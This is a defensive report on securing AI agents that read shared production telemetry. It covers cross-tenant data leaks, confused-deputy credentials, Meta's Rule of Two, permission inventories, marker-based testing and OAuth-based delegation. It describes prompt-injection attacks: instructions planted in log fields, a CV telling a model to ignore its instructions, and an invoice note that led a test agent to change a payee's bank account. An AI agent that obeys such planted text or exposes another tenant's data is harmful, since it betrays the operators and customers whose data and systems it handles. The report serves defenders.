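# Security risks of AI coding and profiling agents in production systems shared by several teams

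## How AI agents read shared production systems

Companies that run large online services increasingly let AI agents read the records their software produces as it runs, to find faults and write faster code. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as a log query or a shell command. The software usually belongs to many teams, or serves many customers, on the same machines. This sharing creates two security risks: an agent may reveal one team's data to another, and text that one party writes may change what the agent does for another.

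### Logs, metrics, traces and profiles

Telemetry is the logs, metrics, traces and profiles that running systems produce about themselves. A log is a timestamped message from a program. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common standard for telemetry, includes one that records a visit to a site's front page: `Started GET "/" for ::1 at 2021-02-23 13:26:23 -0800`. A metric is a number that summarises a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. A trace records one request's path through several services. For example, a request to load a web page may go through a gateway, a backend service and then a database. Each step leaves a timed entry, called a span, and the spans together make up the trace.

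Spans also carry descriptive fields. OpenTelemetry's examples include the URL path, the query string, the visitor's network address and the browser's user-agent string. Whoever sends the request chooses much of that text, so a stranger on the internet can often write into a company's telemetry without an account there.

A profile is a statistical record of which functions use a program's processor time or memory, and a profiler is the software that collects it. To measure processor time, the profiler usually interrupts the program at intervals and records the chain of function calls in progress, as OpenTelemetry's *Profiles* describes. A function that appears in 88 of 1,000 of these samples accounts for roughly 8.8% of the processor time. On Linux, a profiler can do this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, for every process on the machine without changing the programs. OpenTelemetry's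 profiling format reached public alpha only in March 2026, but profiling itself is older. *Herschel* (2026), a paper on profiling language-model services, credits a system called GWP with establishing the practice across whole fleets of machines.

Engineers use metrics, logs, traces and profiles together. In an example from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, an engineer receives an alert for slow responses, goes from the metric to the related logs, follows a trace to the slow service, and opens that service's profile to find the function responsible. An agent doing the same job needs access to all four.

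### Many teams on the same machines

A cluster is a group of machines managed as a single pool. Sharing one saves money and simplifies administration, according to *Multi-tenancy*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager. A tenant is a team or customer whose workloads share infrastructure with others and whose data the operator should keep separate. Tenants that are teams in one company usually trust each other to some degree, and their programs often need to communicate. Tenants that are customers of a software vendor typically have no access to the cluster, and the vendor has to isolate them much more strongly.

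Tenants' programs run in containers, which package each program with its files but share the host machine's kernel. Administrators can also give each tenant a namespace, a named partition of the cluster, and restrict that tenant's users to it.

Telemetry tends to leave these partitions. In one common arrangement described in Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, a collector on each machine can read the log files of every application container there and forwards them to a separate store. Kubernetes does not provide this store, so a rule that confines an engineer to one namespace does not automatically apply to it, and the operator has to write a new rule there. A profiler that samples every process on a machine raises the same problem.

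### Why companies want wide access

Operators could avoid much of the problem by confining each agent to one team's data, but this would make faults that cross team boundaries harder to diagnose. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (Ghosh, Grover et al., 2024) mapped 610 services at Microsoft and found more than 5,500 dependencies between them, about nine per service. One failure can set off alerts in many teams within a short time, and engineers often investigate the related incidents separately. In one case, a bug affected calendar events in the service behind Skype and Teams, and directory information then became less available in Exchange, the mail service. The incident descriptions looked unrelated, so someone with access to only one of the two services would have had little chance of connecting them.

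Meta had automated such investigations before it described agents doing them. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar et al., 2025) describes a platform where Meta's teams turn their troubleshooting procedures into scripts. When a service misbehaves, its script can call the scripts of the services it depends on, which can call others. More than 300 teams use the platform, it runs about 50,000 analyses a day, and the average time to resolve an incident has fallen by 20%. Each script returns structured findings to its caller, which matters for security because a team can learn that the database is at fault without querying the database's logs itself. An agent with a general query tool sees the raw records unless the operator builds a similar layer between the agent and the logs.

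It is less clear how often an investigation needs such broad access. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, a 2025 paper on incidents at Microsoft, found that 90.7% of the incidents that monitoring systems detected went to the correct team on the first attempt. This is some reason to doubt that every agent needs every team's data by default, although a correctly routed incident may still require evidence from a neighbouring service.

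### How an agent calls a tool

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to run queries when it investigates a live system. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reserve "agentic" for systems that keep track of a task across steps, select tools and carry out plans, possibly with human approval at some stages. In their worked example, a service slows down after a routine software release. The agent retrieves the recent changes, runs a few queries on logs, metrics and traces, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature. Any change to the system then has to pass separate checks.

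Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that contains the agent is the host, and each source of tools or data is a server. One server might query logs while another searches code. The Model Context Protocol documentation sets out how a call proceeds:

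1. The host asks each server for its tools. Every tool comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and the host combines them all into one list for the model.
2. The model produces a call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it.
3. The host intercepts the call and sends it to the right server, which runs it.
4. The server returns a result, and the host adds it to the conversation before the model continues.

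The result of a tool call is often ordinary text. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a weather tool receives the location "New York" and returns a few lines on the temperature and conditions. A log tool can return log lines in the same form.

MCP isolates servers from one another. Each server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host keeps the full history and combines material from all the servers, so the model processes log lines from one server together with the operator's instructions, the engineer's question and code from another server.

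This matters because a language model cannot reliably treat some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker can sometimes type a database command into a web form and have the database execute it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database handles the input only as data. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far.

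Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model acts on it as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives through data rather than from the user. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can train models to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark which sections of the text are data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but doubts that anyone will eliminate the weakness the way programmers eliminated a similar one in databases, and recommends designing systems to allow for some attacks succeeding.

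### Meta's Capacity Efficiency platform

Meta described a large deployment of such agents in an April 2026 engineering post. Its Capacity Efficiency Program tries to reduce the computing resources that Meta's products use. Because Meta has more than three billion users, even a 0.1% slowdown can significantly increase electricity use. One part of the program looks for existing code that engineers could make faster. The other catches regressions, which are changes that make the software run slower or use more computing resources. Meta's detection tool, FBDetect, can pick up regressions as small as 0.005% and catches thousands every week, but the engineering time needed to deal with them was the bottleneck.

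Meta built one agent platform with two layers for both kinds of work. The first layer is a set of MCP tools, each of which does one thing: query profiles, fetch experiment results, retrieve configuration history, search code or extract documentation. The second is a set of skills, which encode what experienced engineers know about which tools to use and how to interpret the results. For example, one skill directs the model to look for recent changes in data formats when the slow function converts data for storage or transmission.

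The AI Regression Solver shows how the layers work together. FBDetect first finds a regression in the measurements from production. Meta then looks for the cause, mostly with conventional techniques such as matching the affected functions against recent pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review). At that point the agent takes over:

1. It uses the tools to retrieve the functions that regressed and the pull request that caused the regression, including the exact files and lines that changed.
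2. It applies a skill for that codebase, programming language or type of regression. If additional logging caused the slowdown, for instance, the remedy may be to increase sampling, so that the program records only some of the events.
3. It writes a new pull request with the fix and sends it to the author of the original change for review.

Before this, according to Meta, teams either reversed the offending change, which slowed development, or left it in place and paid for the extra computing.

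Meta reports that automated diagnosis can reduce about 10 hours of manual investigation to about 30 minutes. This is plausible for work that is mostly looking things up in several systems, but Meta doesn't say how many cases the figure is based on or what share of the agent's pull requests authors accept. The figure also excludes the time an engineer spends reviewing the fix. Meta credits the program with recovering hundreds of megawatts of power, but the agents' contribution to that total is unclear.

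The platform's rapid spread may be the most important detail for someone deciding on permissions. Within a year, Meta had used the same foundation for conversational assistants, capacity planning and several other applications, with few or no new data connections, because new agents could reuse the existing tools. This is efficient, but whoever decides what a tool may read is probably also deciding it for later agents, including ones nobody has proposed yet. Meta does not discuss in the post how it limits each agent's access.

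### Netflix's profiling agent

Netflix has used agents for a narrower version of the same task. *AI Agents for Performance* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent that reads a profile from a live service, identifies a resource-intensive pattern and finds the repository containing the code. It then checks out the exact version running in production and proposes a fix. In one service, it found that repeatedly copying a growing table took up 8.8% of processor time during the profiling period. According to Shah, the agent takes under five minutes to reach code review, even in a very large codebase.

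After finding another wasteful pattern in one service's profile, the agent searched other repositories and found the same pattern in seven services. Shah recommends storing such findings in a central catalogue that agents contribute to and that other teams' agents consult. The catalogue is useful for performance, but it also lets text from one team's investigation reach another team's agent. An engineer still approves every change, because an optimisation can break behaviour that the tests don't cover. Shah calls for additional safeguards for agents that plan their own work, including some against prompt injection.

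Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Datadog's DODO are other examples of agents that work from production telemetry.

### How the two risks arise

Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. Meta's Regression Solver and Netflix's agent both stop at proposing a change, which fits that finding. However, an agent that can only read is not necessarily safe.

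Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a payment service has become slow. The agent searches the common log store, retrieves lines from another team's service that happen to contain customers' email addresses, and includes a few of these lines in its answer as evidence. The engineer now has data that the other team should have kept private, even though nobody attacked the system and the agent changed nothing in production. The agent could also expose such data in a pull request or a shared catalogue, where more people would see it.

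Planted text is text that an attacker gets recorded in telemetry to influence an agent. For example, an outsider might send a web request with a sentence addressed to an agent in the browser name, which the service logs as usual. When an agent later investigates errors in that service, it reads the sentence along with the genuine evidence and may follow it, using permissions the outsider never had. Security engineers call a program with wide permissions a confused deputy when someone who lacks those permissions gets the program to use them.

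The attacker may also use planted text to make the agent leak data, for example by copying another tenant's records to a place the attacker can read. Pull request review offers limited protection because human reviewers see the proposed code only after the agent has run its queries.

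## Mapping what the agent can read, who can write it and what it can change

Both risks depend on what the agent can reach, which is often much more than its task needs. Much of this excess access comes from haste. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, describes teams that give an agent a broad service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an ordinary example from GitHub, the code-hosting service. If a user connects an agent with an older type of access token that has the broad "repo" permission, the agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to that user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

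Excess permissions can be a problem before anyone abuses them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) discusses an agent that checked customers' identities in regulated finance. Its tools ran under broad service-account permissions because the company's access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. This created an audit problem because the agent could do things no individual case required, and nobody could justify this in the access review.

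So before choosing permissions, an operator should make an inventory of what the agent can reach.

### One row per source

The inventory has one row for each source the agent can read. Its columns record whose data the source holds, who can influence its text, how sensitive it is, and what the agent can do after reading it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software around an agent similarly label each piece of text, as it arrives, with its source, how far to trust it, and how sensitive it is. The rules for choosing those labels could reasonably come from the inventory.

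For the ownership column, the operator should record everything the agent's credential can retrieve, even if the usual dashboard or query shows less. A shared log store may hold every team's messages even though each team's standard search shows only its own.

The column on who can influence the text is the easiest to get wrong, because a program often writes records containing text that came from elsewhere. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated investigation of intrusions, points out that outsiders can choose the object names and request text that appear in cloud logs. It recommends separating such text from the fields that the cloud provider generates. The inventory can do this by splitting a source into two rows, one for each kind of content.

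Operators should also fill in this column based on the route by which text arrives, and ignore any origin stated in the text. A log line that begins "message from the platform team" may come from anyone who can send a request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on replayed agent sessions in which one planted line defeated a naive provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

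Other teams and suppliers belong in this column too. Another team writes its own log messages and dashboard titles, and the supplier of a software package chooses its function names, error messages and documentation. An attacker can also mislead an agent with false numbers, without writing any text addressed to it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that picks software libraries by their success rates in telemetry. An attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether a single tenant accounts for a disproportionate share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures.

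A scale of low, medium and high is probably enough for sensitivity, as long as the operator rates each source by the most sensitive data it regularly contains. For example, a log that is mostly timings but sometimes includes a password would be rated high.

The last column should distinguish proposing a change from carrying it out, as Bilal and colleagues do. An agent that drafts a pull request has less control over production than one that can merge it. For leaks the distinction matters less, because even a draft can expose data. The entries also need to be specific. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an operator can limit access:

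- the tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- the inputs the agent may give it
- how much data comes back to the model
- what authority the agent may pass to another agent

The permission "can count errors by hour in the logs of these four services" specifies the tool, the input and the output, whereas "can query logs" is too vague to enforce.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

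The most dangerous agents combine access to private data, exposure to text from people the operator doesn't trust, and a way to send data out or change systems. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known version of this test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). His third condition covers only the ability to communicate externally. If an agent meets all three of his conditions, an attacker can plant an instruction in that text and have the agent send the private data out.

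External communication includes any tool that requests a web address or loads an image, because the address can carry data out. A link that the agent shows to a user can do the same if the user clicks on it. Willison also points to an attack on GitHub's MCP server, where one set of tools met all the conditions. The agent could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests that revealed the private content.

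On a shared platform, "external" should mean outside the tenant. The company's security team regards a performance catalogue that the whole company reads as an internal system, but the catalogue can expose a tenant's customer data to other teams.

An agent can gradually come to meet all three conditions without anyone deciding that it should. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system for everyday work. An attacker who plants instructions in any one of these can then extract data from all the others. To catch this, an operator can assess each tool separately and review the combination whenever someone adds a tool. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) similarly sorted the tools on public MCP servers by whether they take in outside text, collect private data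 or disclose it, and then ran the tools to confirm that they could do so.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's test into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If the agent needs all three without starting again from a fresh context, a person has to approve what it does, or the operator needs some other reliable check. ("State" here means anything stored or running, such as a configuration file or a service.)

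The main difference is that Willison's test covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. An agent that cannot send data out, but that planted text could lead to shut down a production service, passes Willison's test and fails Meta's. Willison welcomed the change for this reason in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that can access and change some production systems, is close to the agents in this report. It therefore has to avoid untrustworthy inputs, so Meta proposes filtering everything it reads by author, with people reviewing material that the filter blocks by mistake. This seems workable for source code, because version control records an author for each change. It is much harder for telemetry, because the recorded author of a log line is usually a trusted service, even when an outsider wrote part of the line. Filtering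 logs by service name would therefore let planted text through.

Willison also objected that the first version of Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without that access can write only where mistakes don't matter, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The rule is consistent under this reading, but the operator must decide which systems are sensitive, and most systems on a shared production platform are.

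A different weakness appears when several agents work together. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a test team of five agents that process invoices for a small firm. One agent reads suppliers' email, and others can see private records, approve payments or change the bank's list of payees. Each agent follows the Rule of Two on its own, but the agents pass text to one another. Alhindi traced where text could travel and found that four of the five agents could receive both untrusted text and private data and could also change something.

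Alhindi then sent the team an invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the agent changed the account. No money went to the attacker in these runs, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment to that supplier would have used the new ones. Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with a simple parser that passed on only fixed fields, such as the invoice number and total. The note then reached no agent in 40 runs. The experiment used one email and one small, fairly old model, so the rates won't carry over to other systems, but an attacker could probably use the same route elsewhere, for instance through a shared catalogue like Netflix's.

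Some critics doubt that operators can follow the rule. The security company Sophos argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside context and take action, which pushes agents towards having all three properties. This is true of an agent that investigates faults, which may need to read an outsider's failed request and private code before it can propose a fix. Sophos also notes that the most widely cited attacks are research demonstrations, though many of them worked on real products. Willison lists more than a dozen such products, including Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and says that vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A company that combines tools from different sources has no vendor to do this for it.

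The rule's most important limitation for shared infrastructure, which Meta acknowledges, is that it doesn't deal with excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. Leaks can happen without an attacker, so the operator also has to check whether the task needs each row.

### A worked example with three teams

Suppose teams A, B and C share a platform, and each runs 20 services. Each team has 200 running copies of its services, and the platform spreads all 600 copies at random over 30 machines, with 20 on each. Team B is responsible for search in an online shop and wants an agent to make it faster. The job involves four of B's services.

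The platform team gives the agent a token with access to all telemetry and source code on the platform. The agent can open pull requests, add findings to a company-wide performance catalogue, and run tests on a machine with internet access.

The token covers 60 services and the task needs 4, so its access to the other 56 is unnecessary. Of these, 40 belong to A and C, and 16 are B's own.

The profiler samples whole machines, so profiling one of B's copies also captures the 19 other copies on its machine. Of the 599 other copies on the platform, 400 belong to A and C, so the expected number from those teams on this machine is 19 × 400/599, or about 13. If each service has 10 copies, the four search services have 40 copies on about 23 of the 30 machines. Even a request limited to "profiles from the machines that run search" would therefore profile about 295 of the 400 copies that belong to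 A and C, or nearly three quarters.

The inventory for this agent might look as follows.

| Source | Whose data it holds | Who can influence its text | Sensitivity | What the agent can do after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | All 60 services | Shoppers and other outsiders, through search terms and browser names; all three teams | High: customer details, sometimes passwords | Quote lines in a pull request or the catalogue; send them out from the test machine |
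| Traces | All 60 services | Outsiders, through web addresses and query strings; all three teams | High if query strings contain personal data, otherwise medium | Quote fields in a pull request or the catalogue; send them out from the test machine |
| Profiles | On a typical machine with a copy of B's, about 7 copies from B and 13 from A and C | All three teams and their suppliers, through function names | Medium: other teams' functions and workloads | Choose which code to change; publish function names in the catalogue |
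| Dashboards | All three teams | Any team, through titles and notes; outsiders, by sending traffic that shifts the figures | Medium: traffic and sales figures | Choose what to optimise; cite the figures in support of a change |
| Source code | All three teams | Employees; suppliers, through packages and their documentation | High: private code and any credentials left in it | Propose changes; run the code on the test machine |

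This agent meets all of Willison's conditions. The logs alone contain both private data and text written by outsiders, and the agent can send data out through the test machine.

The operator should first remove the agent's access to the logs and traces of the 56 services that the task doesn't need, because they are highly sensitive and contain a lot of text written by outsiders. A tenant filter, which is enforced outside the model and limits each query to permitted tenants' data, would block access to those of the 40 services belonging to A and C. The operator would need a further restriction by service to block access to those of B's other 16.

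The next step should be to cut off the test machine's internet access. Willison considers the outbound route generally the easiest condition to remove, but it comes second here because closing it would not stop leaks through the agent's answers or the catalogue.

Then the operator can replace whole-machine profiles with profiles of only the four services, which reduces the number of other teams' copies being profiled from about 13 per machine to none. The operator can also limit the agent's source code access to the repositories for those services and any libraries they share. Restricting dashboards is less urgent, but the agent needs only the ones for search.

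Even this smaller set includes shoppers' search terms in the logs of the four services. To make search faster, the agent mostly needs durations, function names and error counts, so the operator could withhold raw log messages and remove query strings from traces. If an engineer occasionally needs an agent to read the raw messages, a separate session that cannot open pull requests or write to the catalogue could do it. That session should pass on only fixed fields, because a free-text summary could carry planted text into the session that writes code, as it did between Alhindi's agents.

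Some untrusted text will remain, because B's code depends on suppliers' packages. The agent can still read private code and propose changes to it. Under Meta's rule, a person therefore has to approve those changes.

### Checking the inventory with markers

An inventory compiled from configuration files may be wrong, so permissions also need to be tested in practice. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditing tool on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The tool identified both Python servers by reading their source code, but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it could not analyse properly. It identified all seven when it ran the servers in a sandbox.

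A simple one is to plant harmless unique markers in each team's telemetry and look for them from the agent's side. The security firm Redfox Cybersecurity recommends this for AI applications with several tenants: set up two isolated tenants, put long random strings in each one's data, and try to retrieve one tenant's strings from the other's session. For the three teams above, the check could work like this:

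1. Each team creates a different random string for every source and plants it. The string can go in a log message, a trace field, a dashboard title or a code comment. For profiles, it can be the name of a function in a small test program that uses enough processor time for the profiler to sample it. The strings contain no instructions or real data.
2. Each team confirms that it can find its own markers. Otherwise, a marker that never reached the store would look like successful isolation.
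3. A tester uses the agent's credential to query every tool directly for the markers of A and C. The tester also gives the agent ordinary tasks, such as finding out why search is slow.
4. A script searches for the markers in the raw tool results, the model's input, and whatever the agent writes to pull requests or the catalogue.
5. If a marker from A or C turns up, the operator traces its route, closes it and runs the check again. The operator also repeats the check after adding a tool or changing a credential.

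Direct queries matter more than the ordinary tasks because they show what the agent could retrieve, not just what it retrieved during a particular task.

Tests of this kind can reveal large leaks. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) probed systems that search a shared collection of documents and pass the results to a model. Without an authorization check, 98–100% of the probes exposed another tenant's data, because the search ranked documents by relevance regardless of who owned them. Adding the check eliminated the leakage. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) applied a similar measure to shared logging and counted 2 leaked entries among the 20 that a tenant could see. That sample is far too small to estimate a general rate, but an operator doesn't really need one, since a single marker from another team shows that the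 separation has failed.

Finding no markers is weaker evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) used planted strings to trace agents back to their owners, and a simple text search recovered every string that its researchers put into a conversation. Strings on web pages did not always reach the model, depending on where they were and how software processed the page first. Fewer got through when a language model extracted the content first, although each string reported still got through more than 60% of the time.

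Telemetry systems also discard and shorten data. If a system keeps 1% of traces at random, a marker placed in one request will probably be lost, but placing it in 500 requests gives about a 99% chance that at least one copy survives. Testers should therefore place each marker in many requests and also search for shortened versions of it.

Markers can also test the column on who can influence the text. The tester sends them from outside the company, in a search term or a browser name, and checks which telemetry fields they reach. Any field where one appears needs "outsiders" in its row. AIOpsShield, a defence against planted text, also uses markers.

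## Choosing whose permissions the agent uses

The inventory shows what an agent can reach with a given credential. The operator also has to choose whose credential the agent uses, because what a log store returns depends on the account that sends the query. An agent can use a service token that many people and programs share, the permissions of the person it is working for, or an identity of its own.

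To compare the three, suppose an engineer on team B is investigating slow searches and suspects that team A's payment service is the cause. The engineer, who can read B's logs but not A's, asks the agent for the payment service's errors from the last hour. The agent sends the query to the log store that all the teams share. The store first authenticates the query by establishing which account sent it, then authorizes or refuses it by checking what that account may read, and finally writes an audit record.

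### A shared service token

A service token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a user name and password. With a shared one, the query goes like this:

1. The agent's log tool sends the token, and the store matches it to a service account called, say, `ops-agent`.
2. `ops-agent` can read every team's logs, so the store returns the payment errors.
3. The store records that `ops-agent` queried the payment logs at 14:05.

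The engineer now has log lines that they did not have permission to read directly from the store. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even if the engineer did not know that A's logs were off limits.

The audit record doesn't reveal the problem, because a query from `ops-agent` looks routine and could have come from anyone who uses the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The trusted agent performed every action, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect. The agencies also warn that attackers can steal tokens that organisations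 protect poorly, share between agents or never change.

Companies sometimes use such tokens simply because they already exist. Polar Signals, which sells profiling software, launched an MCP server in 2025 so that customers' agents could query their profiles. According to Polar Signals' *Introducing Oauth for AI Agents* (2026), customers had to connect with a project token, originally designed for the company's profiler to upload data. Only someone with the "Owner" role could create one, so other engineers who could already query profiles needed an owner's help to do so through an agent. The token could also write data, and it remained valid until an owner revoked it.

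The tokens' write access is the more serious problem, because anyone who obtained a token could presumably have uploaded false profiles and misled every agent that used them to decide which code to optimise. In February 2026, Polar Signals replaced the tokens with OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password. The agent now queries profiles under the user's identity.

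### Delegated access from the user

Polar Signals' new design is an example of delegated access, in which an agent acts with the permissions of the person it serves, or fewer. The same log query now goes differently:

1. The engineer signs in and allows the agent to query logs for them. The agent's query carries a token that identifies the engineer.
2. The store finds that the engineer has no permission to read A's logs, and refuses.
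3. The store records that the engineer tried to query the payment logs.

The engineer can still ask team A for help, or run a diagnostic script from team A that returns a finding without the raw log lines, as scripts on Meta's DrP platform do.

The audit record is still incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish the agent's queries from the engineer's own. Roe-Meschke and Johnson built a system to deal with this problem at Cloudflare, a network and security company. In *WriteGuard*, they give the example of Joe, an imaginary engineer there who has several agents running in the background. One of them closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon while Joe is closing others by hand. Finding the agent at fault takes half an hour, and the damage is hard to repair because the ticketing system has recorded every change under Joe's name.

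Cloudflare nevertheless kept the employee's permissions. Separate accounts for agents would have created a second set of permissions to manage and made it less clear which person was responsible for an agent. Instead, Cloudflare put a layer called WriteGuard in front of its internal MCP servers. When an agent writes something, such as a comment on a proposed code change, WriteGuard labels it as written by an agent session on behalf of a particular person. It also records the user, client program, tool, outcome and duration in a central audit log, leaving out secret values.

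WriteGuard labels writes and lets reads through unchanged, but a leak between tenants usually starts with a read. An operator who copies this design for shared telemetry should therefore also record the agent session behind every log query. Cloudflare sends its audit events in the background to avoid making the agent wait, so an action can finish before there is a reliable record of it. Roe-Meschke and Johnson say that Cloudflare is still working out what delivery guarantees customers will need.

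Delegated access can also give an agent too many permissions. A senior engineer may be able to read all three teams' logs and restart their services, and one planted sentence could make an agent with the same permissions do all of this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything it might do there, and that an agent may proceed where a person would stop. Cloudflare deals with part of this problem by disabling some tools for agents. Its agents can't merge code, for example, even if the employee they work for can.

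### A separate identity for the agent

In the third arrangement, the agent has an account that no person or other agent uses:

1. The agent authenticates as `search-agent`.
2. The store checks what `search-agent` may read. If the operator has limited it to B's four search services, the store refuses the query. If the agent also works for team A and can read the payment logs, the store returns them.
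3. The store records that `search-agent` made the query.

If the agent has its own account, security staff can tell its queries from everyone else's and can disable the account without interrupting other work. The operator can also give the account narrow permissions. This arrangement is the closest to the interim advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, each agent should have a unique identity that distinguishes it from human users, and only the permissions its task requires.

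But the record does not identify the engineer, and the confused deputy problem returns when one agent serves people with different permissions. A separate identity therefore works well on its own when everyone who uses the agent has at least the agent's permissions. An agent that only team B uses, and that can access only B's logs, would usually meet this condition.

### Requiring both the agent and the user to have permission

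For an agent that several teams share, the safest general rule is that it may do something only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission to do it. In set notation:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose an agent that works for teams A and B can read the logs of A's payment service and B's 20 services. An engineer from B can read B's logs and restart B's services. The intersection of their permissions allows only reading B's logs, because the engineer cannot read the payment logs and the agent cannot restart services. If an engineer who can read only A's logs uses the same agent, the intersection allows only reading the payment logs.

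The rule gives little protection when the user can do almost everything. For a platform administrator, the intersection is about as large as the agent's own permissions, so those still need to be small. The rule also checks only the person who asks, but other people may see the answer. For example, Microsoft's documentation says that Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, can post to any Teams channel that the user who signed in to its Teams connector can access. Some members of that channel may not be allowed to read the logs behind the answer.

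To apply the rule, the log store needs to know who both parties are. OAuth token exchange provides a way to do this:

1. The engineer signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that identifies the engineer.
2. The agent obtains a second token that proves which agent it is.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens. The request specifies what the agent wants to access.
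4. The authorization server checks both tokens and issues a new one for the log store.
5. The log store uses the new token to authorize the query, and records both identities.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* documents a request of this kind, in which the agent submits its own token together with the user's. TrueFoundry, a company that makes software for running agents, describes the result in its documentation. The token that TrueFoundry obtains has the user in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the agent in one called `act`, for actor. In the example, the main fields might be:

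```
{
  "sub": "engineer-b",
  "act": { "sub": "search-agent" },
  "aud": "log-store",
  "scope": "logs.read"
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field specifies the service that should accept the token, so a stolen copy should not work elsewhere. The `scope` field limits the token to reading logs, even if the engineer can also delete them.

A token that names both the engineer and the agent does not by itself limit the agent to the permissions they share. If the log store checks only `sub`, the agent can read every log that the engineer can. The store therefore has to check the agent's permissions as well. If it can't, the operator can put a gateway in front of it that looks up both sets of permissions and adds a tenant filter to the query.

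The system should also check permissions for every query. ASD's ACSC and the other agencies warn that a system that checks permissions only when it starts may keep acting on an approval that is no longer valid. For example, an engineer who leaves team A at noon should not be able to keep reading A's logs through a session that began that morning.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft combines these arrangements differently in Azure SRE Agent. When an operator creates an agent, Azure also creates a managed identity for it, an account for software whose credentials Azure looks after. This identity receives permission to read logs and metrics from the groups of cloud resources the operator selects. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent first tries each action with this identity. If the identity lacks permission, the agent can ask an administrator to let it temporarily use theirs.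 During an in-depth investigation, it can keep using them until the task ends.

The agent can do whatever its own identity allows, plus whatever an administrator agrees to lend. Its access is closer to the union of its own permissions and the administrator's than to their intersection. This arrangement is reasonable for an occasional repair, because an administrator has to consent. But it doesn't protect the logs, since the agent's own identity can already read them.

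Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends the "Standard User" role for first responders and other engineers who diagnose faults. They can chat with the agent and run diagnostics, and the documented requirements do not include permission to read the underlying logs. If one agent covers the resources of teams A and B, an engineer on B might be able to get A's payment errors from it.

Microsoft's August 2026 article on the product's design, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, describes how a shared agent can become a confused deputy. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it, so the caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available in a session. This rule has the same purpose as the intersection. However, a role such as Standard User controls what someone may do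 with the agent, not whether they may read team A's logs. Before relying on the rule to separate teams' logs, a company with several tenants should plant a marker in A's logs and have an engineer from B ask the agent for it. If the agent returns the marker, the company could run a separate agent for each team.

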